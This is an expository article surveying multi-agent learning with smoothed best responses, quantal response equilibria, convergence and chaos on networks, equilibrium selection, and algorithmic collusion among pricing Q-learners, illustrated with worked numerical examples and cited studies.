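Let p and q be the QRE probabilities of Up and Left, and suppose Row is currently off by a small amount x and Column by y. Up's advantage for Row is 10q − 1, so it changes by 10y. Under the logit rule, a small change in an action's advantage changes its probability by λ × p(1 − p) times as much. Row's smoothed best response therefore moves by ay, where a = 10λp(1 − p). Column's moves by −bx, where b = 10λq(1 − q), and the minus sign is there because Column avoids Left when Up becomes more likely. After one update,

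new x = (1 − η)x + ηay and new y = (1 − η)y − ηbx.

To see whether these errors shrink, measure their size by bx² + ay². When you put in the new values and multiply out, the terms containing xy cancel, leaving

new size = ((1 − η)² + η²K) × old size, where K = ab = (10λ)²p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

The errors shrink if the multiplier is below 1, which requires η²(1 + K) to be less than 2η, so η must be below 2/(1 + K). They shrink fastest when η is half that limit. The last column of the table gives the number of updates needed to cut x and y to about a tenth at that step size.

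| λ | K | Limit on step size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | none (full steps work) | 5 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 8 |
| 10 | 81 | 0.025 | 370 |
| 100 | 8,100 | 0.00025 | 37,000 |

Less random agents have to learn more slowly. At high precision, p and q stay near 0.1, so K is about 0.81λ² and the limit on the step size is about 2.5/λ². Making the agents ten times more precise therefore requires steps a hundred times smaller, because both players' reactions become ten times sharper and each reacts to the other.

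If the steps are too large, the players end up in a cycle. At λ = 1 with full steps, Row plays Up 28% of the time for two rounds, then 59% for two rounds, and repeats this indefinitely. Column alternates in the same way between playing Left 0.7% and 14% of the time. Here even the averages differ from the QRE, with Up at 44% instead of 39% and Left at 7% instead of 5%.

Smooth Q-learning has the same limit in this game, with α in place of η, if the agents update on expected payoffs. Rescaling rewards can therefore stop agents from settling down. Two agents with λ = 1 and α = 0.5 settle down, but multiplying their rewards by ten makes them behave as if λ were 10, which makes α twenty times too large. Smoothed fictitious play avoids this problem because its steps shrink over time. The observation in round t has weight 1/t, which drops below 0.025 after 40 rounds and below 0.00025 after about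 4,000.

The agents stabilise because their probabilities respond gradually to payoffs. The random draws play no part in this calculation, and two agents that could observe each other's probabilities directly would benefit just as much. Agents that see only each other's draws have noisier information, so with a fixed step size they keep fluctuating around the QRE instead of stopping at it.

### Competition on a network

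With small enough steps, the players in the lopsided game settle at any finite precision. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) prove a much more general version of this for smooth Q-learning in continuous time, the limit of very small steps. Their agents sit on a network, and each plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same mixed strategy in all of them. Payoffs must sum to zero across the whole network, possibly after multiplying each agent's payoffs by a positive weight. If every agent has a positive exploration rate (1/λ), there is exactly one QRE, and the agents converge to it from any starting point that gives every action some probability.

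The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write D(p, x) for the divergence between the QRE p and the agents' current strategies x, adding up the agents' individual divergences with their weights. Competition by itself would leave D unchanged, because the payoff terms cancel across the network, as the xy terms did above. Only the effect of exploration remains:

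rate of change of D(p, x) = −Σ wₖTₖ(D(pₖ, xₖ) + D(xₖ, pₖ)),

where wₖ is agent k's weight and Tₖ its exploration rate. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the QRE. D shrinks at a rate of at least the smallest Tₖ, so halving everyone's exploration halves the guaranteed speed.

Without exploration, that pull disappears. In their simulation of a lopsided matching pennies game, the two agents circled the Nash equilibrium indefinitely when neither explored, but both settled when just one did. This didn't carry over to a seven-agent network game with infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which each agent tried to match one neighbour and mismatch the other. In 100 runs without exploration, some agents ended up with a different mixed strategy each time. When only the first three agents explored, the strategies of agents 4 and 6 still varied from run to run. When all seven explored,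 every run ended at the same point.

*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to large populations whose members start with different strategies. The agents apply the logit rule to their regrets, which measure how much better each action would have done on average than what the agent actually played. Differences in strategy within each population disappear over time. The populations then converge to a unique QRE in weighted zero-sum networks, and to a connected set of QREs in networks based on potential games.

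### Many agents and chaos

Outside these families of games, learning can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting strategies grow exponentially. Nobody can then predict the agents' behaviour far ahead, even if the learning rule contains no randomness. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes chaos even with only two players, in a form of matching pennies where play moves between two states and the agents care about future rewards. Adding exploration suppressed the chaos and brought the agents towards a mixed equilibrium.

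More players make chaos more likely. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, recount a 2018 study by Sanders, Farmer and Galla, which found that chaotic learning becomes more common as the number of players grows. In that study, everyone's payoff depended on everyone else. Hussain and colleagues point out that agents often deal with only a few others, and prove that smooth Q-learning in continuous time converges to a unique QRE in any network game if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

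1/λ > ½ × δ × (the largest number of neighbours any agent has).

The number δ measures how far the two-player games are from being zero-sum. If every pair's payoffs cancel, δ is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough. In a network version of Shapley's game, δ is 2. When fifteen agents are arranged in a ring, each has two neighbours, and an exploration rate above 2 guarantees convergence. Adding agents to the ring doesn't change this threshold, because each agent still has two neighbours. If all fifteen are connected to each other, the guarantee requires a rate above 14.

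With an exploration rate of 14, an agent is only about twice as likely to choose an action as one worth 10 points less, so the agents may settle at a QRE where they hardly respond to their payoffs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less exploration may be enough, and simulations can show how much agents need.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, simulated smooth Q-learning on random networks in which every pair of agents had the same chance of being connected. They varied that chance, the number of agents and the exploration rate, which was the same for all agents. Each run lasted 4,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. A run counted as settled if, over the last 300 steps, no probability in any agent's strategy varied by more than about 0.001% of its highest value. For each number of agents and chance of connection, they looked for the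 lowest exploration rate at which all 50 simulations settled.

Denser networks needed more exploration. One game was a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie is worth 0.5 to one player and −0.3 to the other. When each pair of agents had a 5% chance of being connected, networks of more than 150 agents settled at exploration rates below 2. At a 75% chance, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents. Each agent in that smaller network has about 18 neighbours on average, compared with about 7 in the sparse network of 150. The same pattern appeared in Shapley's game and in a game the theorems don't cover, where payoffs differed from one connection to the next.

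Another experiment ran 1,024 simulations of 200 agents divided into five communities, some more tightly connected than others. The loosely connected communities settled at lower exploration rates. A designer might therefore be able to set a lower rate for those communities instead of one high rate for the whole network.

The simulated agents had an easier task than most real ones. They updated the score of every action in every round, using the expected payoff against the others' mixed strategies. An agent that sees only the result of the action it took learns from much noisier data, so these thresholds are probably optimistic for such agents.

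### Which mixed equilibria can agents learn?

More exploration makes agents settle, but at a point further from Nash equilibrium. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) study when agents can settle close to the equilibrium if the smoothing and the step size are reduced together. As in the lopsided game, each agent moves a fraction η (the step size) of the way towards its smoothed best response, but the paper covers any number of players and a wide range of smoothing rules. The smoothing parameter β, which is 1/λ in the logit case, determines how close the resting point is to the Nash equilibrium, and η determines whether the agents reach that resting point and how fast.

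The answer depends on how the players' incentives respond to each other. So and Ma collect these responses in a matrix called the game Jacobian. In the lopsided game, Up's advantage rises by 10 per unit of q and Left's advantage falls by 10 per unit of p, so the matrix is

J = [0, 10; −10, 0].

The diagonal is zero because a player's own mixture doesn't change the payoffs of its actions. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof. If one has a negative real part, another must have a positive one, and disturbances grow in some direction. Otherwise, all of them are purely imaginary, so the incentives push the players around the equilibrium without pushing them away from it. Averaging, the (1 − η) part of the update, can then make the players spiral inward.

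Players also differ in how they smooth, and an uncoupled agent doesn't know how the others do it. For this reason, So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable only if the eigenvalues remain imaginary however the players' responses are rescaled. The lopsided game meets this condition, because multiplying Row's responses by r and Column's by c gives eigenvalues of ±10i√(rc), which are always imaginary.

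At λ = 10, the effort game from the previous section has a QRE in which both players choose high effort 33% of the time, but learning moves players away from it. If both become one percentage point more likely to choose high effort, their smoothed best responses rise by 2.2 points, so each update takes them further from the QRE, whatever the step size. Near the QREs at 2% and 99.7%, the responses change by far less than the players' probabilities do, so players who start near either one move towards it.

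If a game's only Nash equilibrium is mixed and lies in a uniformly stable region, So and Ma prove that for any β small enough, players who start close enough to the smoothed equilibrium converge to it when

η ≤ ½ × β² / (β² + W²),

where W is a constant. With β = 1/λ this becomes ½/(1 + λ²W²), which has the same form as the limit 2/(1 + K) in the lopsided game but is more cautious.

The smoothed equilibrium differs from the Nash equilibrium by an error proportional to β, meaning that no player could gain more than that by switching strategies. Reaching this equilibrium takes a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/η, and so to 1/β². The smallest error achievable after T updates is therefore about T^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many updates. In the lopsided game, similarly, raising λ from 10 to 100 brings the QRE about ten times closer to Nash but takes a hundred times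 as many updates.

The guarantee also covers equilibria in which players never use some of their actions, provided those actions are strictly worse than the ones they use. Smoothing players still choose the worse actions occasionally, but when β is small, they do so too rarely to disrupt learning. Only the game restricted to the remaining actions has to be uniformly stable.

So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, some smoothing rule exists under which no step size lets the players settle there once β is small enough. The three-player mismatching game shows this with the ordinary logit rule. When the next player's mix shifts by one point, a player's smoothed best response moves λ/2 points the other way. Because the players form a circle, these responses produce two eigenvalues with a real part of λ/4, of which averaging can offset at most 1. Players with small enough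 steps therefore settle at even mixing when λ is below 4, but they spiral away at any step size when λ is above 4.

### Stable does not always mean good for everyone

So and Ma link this stability to the players' common interest. If a mixed equilibrium lies in a uniformly stable region, no nearby change of strategies would make every player better off, counting only the parts of their payoffs that they can influence. They call this a form of collective rationality.

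Suppose two players with two actions each move away from a mixed equilibrium by x and y. The parts of their gains that depend on their own choices are axy and bxy, where a and b are now the two nonzero entries of the game Jacobian. In the lopsided game these are 10 and −10, so any joint change that helps one player hurts the other. In the effort game both are positive, so both players gain if they raise their effort together. When both are positive, each player's move also encourages the other's, so learning carries them away from the equilibrium. Players therefore can't get stuck at a mixed equilibrium that they could both improve on in this way.

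Learning agents can get stuck at a strict equilibrium, where each player has a single best action. If both players in the effort game choose low effort, each would lose by switching alone, so small disturbances die out, although both would gain by switching together. The incentives that make the mixed equilibrium unstable are too weak here to move the players away from low effort, because high effort is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 40% likely to choose it.

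The qualification about what players can influence matters because a learnable equilibrium can be collectively rational in So and Ma's sense and still leave both players much worse off than they could be. Suppose Row gets a bonus of 20 whenever Column plays Left, and Column gets 20 whenever Row plays Up. Neither bonus depends on the recipient's own action, so neither affects learning, and the players still converge towards 10% Up and 10% Left. At that equilibrium, Row averages 2.9 and Column 1.1. If they agreed on Up and Left, Row would get 29 and Column 11.

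So and Ma use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how strict equilibria can be collectively irrational, but mutual defection would count as collectively rational under their own definition. Each player's gain from mutual cooperation comes entirely from what the other player does. Many of the harms people worry about when AI agents interact, such as congestion or pollution, are similar in that one agent's choice harms others without changing which action is best for them. Learning rules that respond only to an agent's own incentives don't account for such harms, however much the agents randomise.

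## Which outcome do randomising agents reach, and can exploration lead them to collude?

In many games, learning agents could settle on any of several outcomes, some far better for them than others. In the effort game, choosing high effort lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, and each player gains 1 if both choose it. At λ = 10, learning agents can settle into choosing high effort either 2% or 99.7% of the time, depending on where they start. A temporary change in λ can permanently move them from one outcome to the other.

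### When an equilibrium disappears

Suppose both players are stuck choosing high effort 2% of the time. A designer slowly lowers λ and then raises it again, giving them time to settle at each value. The middle column of the table shows how often they choose high effort. The last column shows the results of the same procedure when extra effort costs 0.6 and the players start out choosing high effort.

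| λ | Effort costs 0.4 | Effort costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 6% | 94% |
| 7 | 14% | 86% |
| 6.8 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 again | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Little changes until λ falls below about 6.9, where the low-effort QRE in the middle column meets the unstable QRE above it and both vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). Just above this threshold, a player who becomes one percentage point more likely to choose high effort makes the other almost one point more likely to do so. Below it, the probability of high effort keeps rising until both players are very likely to choose it. Raising λ back to 10 doesn't undo the change, because the players are now close to the high-effort QRE, which also exists at that value.

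In the first game the disruption leaves both players about 0.6 better off, and in the second it leaves them about 0.4 worse off. The difference depends on which action is better against an opponent who tosses a coin. Against that opponent, high effort gains 0.1 on average if it costs 0.4, and loses 0.1 if it costs 0.6. In a symmetric game like this, game theorists use "risk-dominant" for the equilibrium where both players take the better action against a coin-tosser. Heavy smoothing makes all agents behave roughly like coin-tossers, so they settle at the risk-dominant equilibrium when they sharpen their choices again.

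In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove results of this kind for smooth Q-learning in two-player coordination games. In one of their examples, a stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 3 each, two who both hunt hare get 1.5 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 2. The incentives are 2.5 times those of the effort game with a cost of 0.6, so the good equilibrium disappears when λ drops below about 2.8. In their simulation, agents who began near the stag equilibrium ended up hunting hare, for half the payoff, after exploration rose and fell once. When the players' interests are aligned like this, enough exploration by just one of them has the same effect.

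Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any factor, however large, temporary exploration multiplies every agent's payoff by at least that much in some games and divides it by at least that much in others. For example, suppose each stag hunter also gives the other player a bonus of 297. Like the bonuses added to the lopsided game, this doesn't change how the agents learn, but their payoffs now fall from 300 each to 1.5.

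The outcome is harder to predict when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. In a game where one equilibrium pays the two agents 1.5 and 1 and the other pays them 1 and 2, Leonardos and Piliouras kept the first agent's exploration schedule fixed and changed the second agent's, which changed the equilibrium the pair reached. The final exploration rates alone were not enough to predict which equilibrium that would be.

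Something similar happens in larger games. In one of their simulations, two agents with ten actions each started near each of the 100 possible action pairs and settled at many different points. After a cycle of heavy exploration, all 100 runs finished at the best of these points. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, studied randomly generated games with many actions and calculated the exploration rate above which agents reach the same point from any start. That rate rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. When many players have identical payoffs, it is roughly twice the rate for a zero-sum game with the same number of players.

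### Which outcomes survive rare mistakes?

So far the agents have moved smoothly, as if they responded to each other's probabilities. Individual draws can also move them from one equilibrium to another, even if λ never changes. Agents who sometimes make mistakes will eventually visit every outcome, so we need to compare how much time they spend in each. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time they spend there doesn't shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer.

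In each round of log-linear learning, one player, picked at random, makes a logit choice based on the others' current actions, while everyone else repeats their last action. In a potential game with potential function φ, the long-run share of time spent at each combination of actions is proportional to exp(λφ).

The effort game shows why. Set φ to 0 when both players choose low effort. A player who switches alone to high effort loses 0.4, so φ is −0.4 there. If the other player follows, that player gains 0.6, which brings φ to 0.2. A revising player whose opponent chooses low effort is exp(−0.4λ) times as likely to choose high as low. Over the long run, the players must move from "both low" to "one high" as often as they move back, so they must spend exp(−0.4λ) times as much time in "one high" as in "both low". The same argument applies to "one high" and "both high".

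At λ = 10, the players spend 88% of their time at "both high" and 12% at "both low". At λ = 20, the shares are 98% and 2%. As λ grows, the share of time spent at the combination with the highest potential approaches 100%. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) notes that variants of log-linear learning select potential maximisers in potential games generally.

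The outcome with the highest potential doesn't always have the highest payoff. In the stag hunt, a player loses 1 by switching alone from stag to hare and 1.5 by switching alone from hare to stag, so the potential is higher when both hunt hare. Log-linear learners end up hunting hare, even though both would rather hunt stag.

At λ = 20, players at "both low" take about 6,000 revisions on average to reach "both high", and about 325,000 to return. An observer who watched a few thousand revisions could easily mistake "both low" for the permanent outcome.

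The outcome depends on the kind of mistake players make as well as the number needed to leave an equilibrium. If the revising player is epsilon-greedy, one random mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and its probability doesn't depend on how much payoff it loses. The players therefore divide their time equally between "both high" and "both low", however small ε is. If mistakes become less likely as the payoff loss grows, the players favour "both high", because leaving it loses them more.

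### A learning rule that favours the worst-off player

In Wang and Wu's model, the player most likely to disrupt an outcome is whoever expects the lowest payoff from it. Each player holds a belief about how the others behave in every situation and plays a smoothed best response to it. Play is divided into long blocks called epochs, during which nobody changes strategy. At the end of an epoch, each player

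1. decides at random whether to test its belief against what it observed,
2. replaces the belief with a randomly drawn one if the test rejects it,
3. sometimes replaces a belief that passes too, with probability ξ^f(V), and
4. works out a new smoothed best response if its belief has changed.

Here V is the total discounted payoff the player expects under its belief, f is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and f(V) = V. A player who expects a payoff of 2 then discards a working belief in one in 10,000 tests, and a player who expects 3 does so in one in a million.

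This model has two sources of randomness. Action noise comes from the smoothed best response and affects every move within an epoch. Exploration of beliefs happens only between epochs and may change a player's whole strategy. Wang and Wu let ξ go to zero but keep the action noise at a small fixed level, so the agents still randomise their moves in the limit. This noise helps the tests because opponents occasionally reach situations they would otherwise avoid, and players can see how those opponents behave there. But the exploration of beliefs determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

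Their main theorem shows that in every stochastically stable state, each player's belief is approximately right and the strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Among all states that meet these conditions, the stochastically stable ones maximise the lowest f(V) of any player. If all players use the same f, this means maximising the payoff of the worst-off player.

The proof depends on how play leaves a state where all beliefs are right. At least one player has to explore, most likely the one with the lowest f(V). That player may draw a belief that makes it behave in a way nobody expected. Everyone's belief is then wrong, including the explorer's own, so the tests reject them all and every player draws a new belief at random. Play can then reach any other consistent state without further exploration. How hard a state is to leave is therefore determined only by that state, not by where play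 goes next, and play spends almost all its time in the states that are hardest to leave.

For example, a game might have two equilibria, one with payoffs of 5 and 2 and the other with payoffs of 3 and 3. The first has the larger total, but the player who receives 2 explores with probability 0.0001. When both players receive 3, each explores with probability 0.000001. If both equilibria are equally easy to enter, the agents therefore spend about 98% of their time at the one where both receive 3.

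A player can shift this result in its own favour by being harder to satisfy, and so exploring more readily. If the first player uses f(V) = V/2, the lowest values become 2 at the first equilibrium and 1.5 at the second, and the agents now favour the first, where the payoffs are 5 and 2.

The theorem assumes that the tolerance for wrong beliefs and the action noise are small, and that the set of possible beliefs is fine enough. Players' observations must let them distinguish any two ways their opponents might behave, and play must be able to reach every situation. Test errors must be rarer than exploration, so epochs must lengthen as ξ falls. Each player must also have some belief available that would lead it to surprise all the others. The theorem doesn't specify how long the agents take to reach the favoured states. The rarer exploration is, the longer they can stay in a bad state.

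### Why the firms end up colluding

Wang and Wu apply this result to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, produce whole units and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the usual one-shot equilibrium each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. But either firm could then raise its output to 4 and earn 20, so producing 3 each is not an equilibrium if the firms compete only once.

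Firms that meet repeatedly and remember recent output can sustain collusion. Each produces 3 unless a firm has departed from this rule in the last two periods, in which case each produces 4. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods. Cheating is unprofitable if the firm values a unit of profit next period at more than about 0.62 of a unit today. Producing 4 forever is also an equilibrium, but it gives each firm a profit of only 16 per period, compared with 18 under collusion. The firms are more likely to abandon the equilibrium with the lower profit, so the learning rule favours collusion even though nobody programmed the firms to maximise their joint profit.

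Wang and Wu's general result covers any number of firms, whose costs may differ. It requires that some combination of outputs give every firm more profit than the one-shot equilibrium does, that all firms use the same f, and that the conditions of the main theorem hold. They prove that if the firms are also patient enough, remember enough periods and observe output accurately enough, learning parameters exist for which every stochastically stable state is collusive. In these states, the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms have identical costs and the one-shot equilibrium is symmetric, each can get arbitrarily close to the best profit they could all earn by producing equal amounts. In the example, that is the full monopoly profit. Longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit in the favoured states, though small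 errors in beliefs could slightly lower its actual profit.

Pricing software may not meet the conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable. The firms in their model know the demand curve and can calculate best responses to their beliefs. They also change strategy only at the ends of shared epochs, and they restart the game many times to collect data about its opening periods. The calculation grows quickly with memory. With 100 possible observations per period, a memory of five periods gives ten billion histories.

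### Q-learners without memory

Most research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learners, which are much simpler agents and usually explore by the epsilon-greedy rule. Researchers often test them in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating stands for charging a high price and defecting stands for undercutting.

Agents that can't remember the last round can't punish a defector, yet they sometimes cooperate for long periods. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute this to Q-learners updating only the score of the action they took. Two cooperating agents with low scores for defection will cooperate forever if they never explore, because they never learn what defecting would earn. Xu and Zhao prove that exploration eventually ends this cooperation. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, price competition and some auctions, only the competitive outcome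 is stochastically stable under epsilon-greedy exploration.

Competition can take a very long time to arrive, and in Xu and Zhao's simulations that time grew faster than exponentially as the agents put more weight on the future. The agents add the discounted value of their best current score to each payoff they receive. While prices are high, this credits even a foolishly low price with the profits that will follow it, so its score rises when an agent explores it. Later, when the agents undercut each other, low prices earn less than their inflated scores, and both agents return to higher prices. Each cycle makes the scores more accurate, but exploration then inflates them again. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from exploring unprofitable prices, competition arrived much sooner.

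Exploration has mixed effects on cooperation in *Learned Collusion* (2023) as well. Agents stuck in mutual defection need to try cooperating at the same moment to discover that it benefits them, so more exploration helps them escape, but it also shortens the cooperation that follows.

Cooperation can survive in the long run if agents choose an action less often the worse they expect it to be, as under the logit rule. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to predict whether memoryless learners will cooperate or defect as experimentation stops. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), Dolgopolov's analysis gives only mutual defection under the epsilon-greedy rule but allows some cooperation under the logit rule, for certain payoffs and learning rates.

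Firms may not choose enough exploration to end collusion, even though each wants to undercut the others. Conjeaud studies two players who each choose a constant exploration rate for a memoryless epsilon-greedy Q-learner and then collect its average payoff, and proves that both earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium. This is because a player can always beat that payoff by switching exploration off. If only the other player's agent explores, the non-exploring agent settles on defection and profits from the explorer's occasional cooperation. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.1, it averages 1.2, while the explorer gets 0.95. If neither agent explores, both average more than the competitive payoff of 1.

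In simulations, the players didn't switch exploration off completely. A player that explores more than its rival discovers sooner that defection is profitable, and can exploit the rival until the rival discovers this too. This gives both players an incentive to explore more than would be best for them jointly, which weakens collusion but doesn't end it.

### Q-learners that remember the last round

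A memory of one round lets agents respond to what just happened. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two such agents using a close relative of Q-learning. When exploration is rare, only three strategies can be stable if both agents use them:

- Always defect.
- Grim trigger: cooperate only if both cooperated last time.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate if both took the same action last time, and defect otherwise.

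If exploration makes one of two win-stay, lose-shift agents defect, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. Two grim trigger agents would instead keep defecting until both happen to explore cooperation in the same round, which occurs about once in 40,000 rounds at ε = 0.01.

Too much exploration makes win-stay, lose-shift impossible, and Barfuss and Meylahn give the exact condition. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator, the strategy requires agents to value the next round at more than 0.51 of the current one if the exploration rate ε is 0.01, and at more than 0.73 if ε is 0.2. Above about ε = 0.33, the strategy is impossible however much agents value the next round.

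Barfuss and Meylahn then separated exploration from the noise in learning. In one version, the agents explored but updated their scores using exact averages, as if they had unlimited data between updates. At most 40–50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when both the exploration rate and the learning rate were low. In the other version, the agents learned from limited batches of actual play, and the share rose to over 80%. Chance runs of payoffs moved agents away from the two less cooperative strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Noise in learning therefore helped cooperation, although the exploration rate still had to be low. The comparison used only a few example settings, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

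*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift with little or no exploration. Their initial scores for cooperation must be high enough, and if they explore, the learning rate must be small. Repeated mutual defection lowers the score for defecting after mutual defection until cooperating scores higher. The agents then alternate between cooperating and defecting until the score for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls below the score for continuing to cooperate. The proof assumes self-play, where both agents use the same table of scores, so their strategies change together. Copies of one program that share what they learn might meet this assumption, but rival firms' separately trained agents would not.

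In most of this work, exploration is absent or fades away, but a firm might keep exploring to track changing demand. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, hold both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant. The agents then never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the fraction of time they spend on each pair of strategies. To predict whether cooperation will dominate, the paper compares how far the better action's score is ahead of the other's under win-stay, lose-shift and under always defect. A run of bad luck is less likely to reverse a larger lead. The predictions achieved F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means perfect classification. Cooperation can therefore persist even when agents remember only the last round and never stop exploring.

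### Cooperation at whose expense?

Whether it is good for agents to learn to cooperate depends on who is affected. Barfuss and Meylahn present their results both as guidance for designing cooperative machines and as background for rules against collusion. If two delivery robots share a narrow corridor and each sometimes gives way, both get through faster and nobody else loses. A designer would want learning rules that reach this outcome, and Wang and Wu's rule would also help whichever robot does worst.

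In the Cournot example, each firm gains 2 by colluding, but the price rises from 4 to 6 and buyers get 6 units instead of 8. Buyers' surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 compared with the firms' combined gain of 4. The learning rule protects the worst-off firm but not the buyers, because they aren't players in the game and their losses don't make anyone explore.

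The harm also depends on how long the high prices last, so Meylahn and Schäfer prefer to measure the time agents spend colluding rather than the chance that they end up colluding. Today's buyers benefit little from a competitive outcome that takes millions of rounds to arrive. Meylahn and Schäfer add that this kind of collusion is most likely legal under current antitrust law.

Evidence from real markets is more limited than evidence from simulations. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but only when several competitors had also adopted it. Xu and Zhao describe this finding as indirect evidence of algorithmic collusion.

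## When does randomness protect an agent from an adversary, and when does it expose it?

In a zero-sum game, an adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, and it may study the agent for weaknesses before it acts. Randomness can help protect the agent, but only if the agent gets the probabilities roughly right.

### Mixing against an opponent who knows the probabilities

In the lopsided game, suppose Row plays Up with probability p and Column knows p. Column loses 9p on average by playing Left, or 1 − p by playing Right, and picks the smaller loss. Raising p increases the loss from Left and reduces the loss from Right, so Row does best where the two are equal, at p = 0.1. Row then averages 0.9 whatever Column does. Game theorists call this minimax mixing, because it minimises the most that the opponent can gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely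 many actions has such a strategy. In these games the minimax strategies are also the Nash equilibrium strategies.

As in matching pennies, this protection doesn't extend to the draws. A Column who knew each one in advance would never pay anything.

Minimax mixing also stops Row from exploiting a bad opponent. If Column chose its moves by coin toss, Row could average 4.5 a round by always playing Up, but the minimax mix would still average 0.9.

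### How exploitable is a smoothing agent?

Exploitability is how much less than the value of the game a strategy earns against an opponent who best-responds to it. The minimax mix has an exploitability of zero. A smoothing agent's probabilities come from its own payoffs, so they usually differ from the minimax ones. For the table, each player's QRE mixture at each precision is held fixed while the other player best-responds. When Row plays Up with probability p above 10%, Column's best response is to always play Right, and Row averages 1 − p.

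| λ | Up | Row's average against a best response | Row's exploitability | Column's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nash | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Making an agent less random doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. As the precision λ rises from zero, Column's exploitability drops to zero near λ = 0.55 and stays below 0.06 after that, but Row at first becomes easier to exploit. At λ = 0.2, Column still plays Left 27% of the time, which makes Up worth about 2.5 to Row and Down only 0.7. Row therefore plays Up more often. This is a sensible response to Column's errors, but it leaves Row exposed to an opponent who always plays Right. At higher precision, Column rarely plays Left, so Up is no longer attractive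 and Row moves back towards playing it 10% of the time. Row's exploitability peaks near λ = 0.19, and at any positive λ below about 0.55 Row is easier to exploit than if it had tossed a coin.

At λ = 10, the remaining weakness is small and hard to find. A Column player who knew nothing about Row would have to watch roughly 750 rounds to tell 12.4% from 10% with any confidence, and would then gain 0.02 per round.

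### Exploiting an opponent who smooths

Row can also gain by modelling Column as a quantal responder, a player who follows a smoothed best response. Suppose Column uses the logit rule with λ = 1 and can observe Row's probabilities. If Row plays Up 19% of the time, Left is 0.9 points worse for Column than Right, but Column still plays it 29% of the time. Row averages 0.19 × 9 × 0.29 + 0.81 × 0.71, or about 1.07 points. If Row played Up more often, it would win more on average when Column chose Left, but Column would choose Left less often.

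Row does worse with a more obvious method, which is to best-respond to Column's current mixture, let Column adjust, and repeat until neither wants to change. This stops only when Column plays Left 10% of the time, because at any higher rate Row would still prefer Up. To get Column down to 10%, Row has to play Up 32% of the time, and by then Column has learned not to make the mistakes Row was trying to exploit.

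| What Row does | Up | Against a smoothing Column (λ = 1) | Against a best-responding Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax mix | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anticipates Column's reaction | 19% | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Best-responds until play settles | 32% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Smooths too (QRE) | 39% | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, call the second row a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium and the third a quantal Nash equilibrium. They prove that for any logit responder there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash strategy earns less than the ordinary Nash strategy. In this example the two strategies earn the same, but the quantal Nash strategy is much more exploitable.

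The table's last column shows what Row risks if Column is fully rational. Row can lose more by misjudging Column's precision, λ. If Row believed λ was 0.2, it would play Up 56% of the time and expect an average payoff of 1.75. If λ were actually 1, Row would average 0.49.

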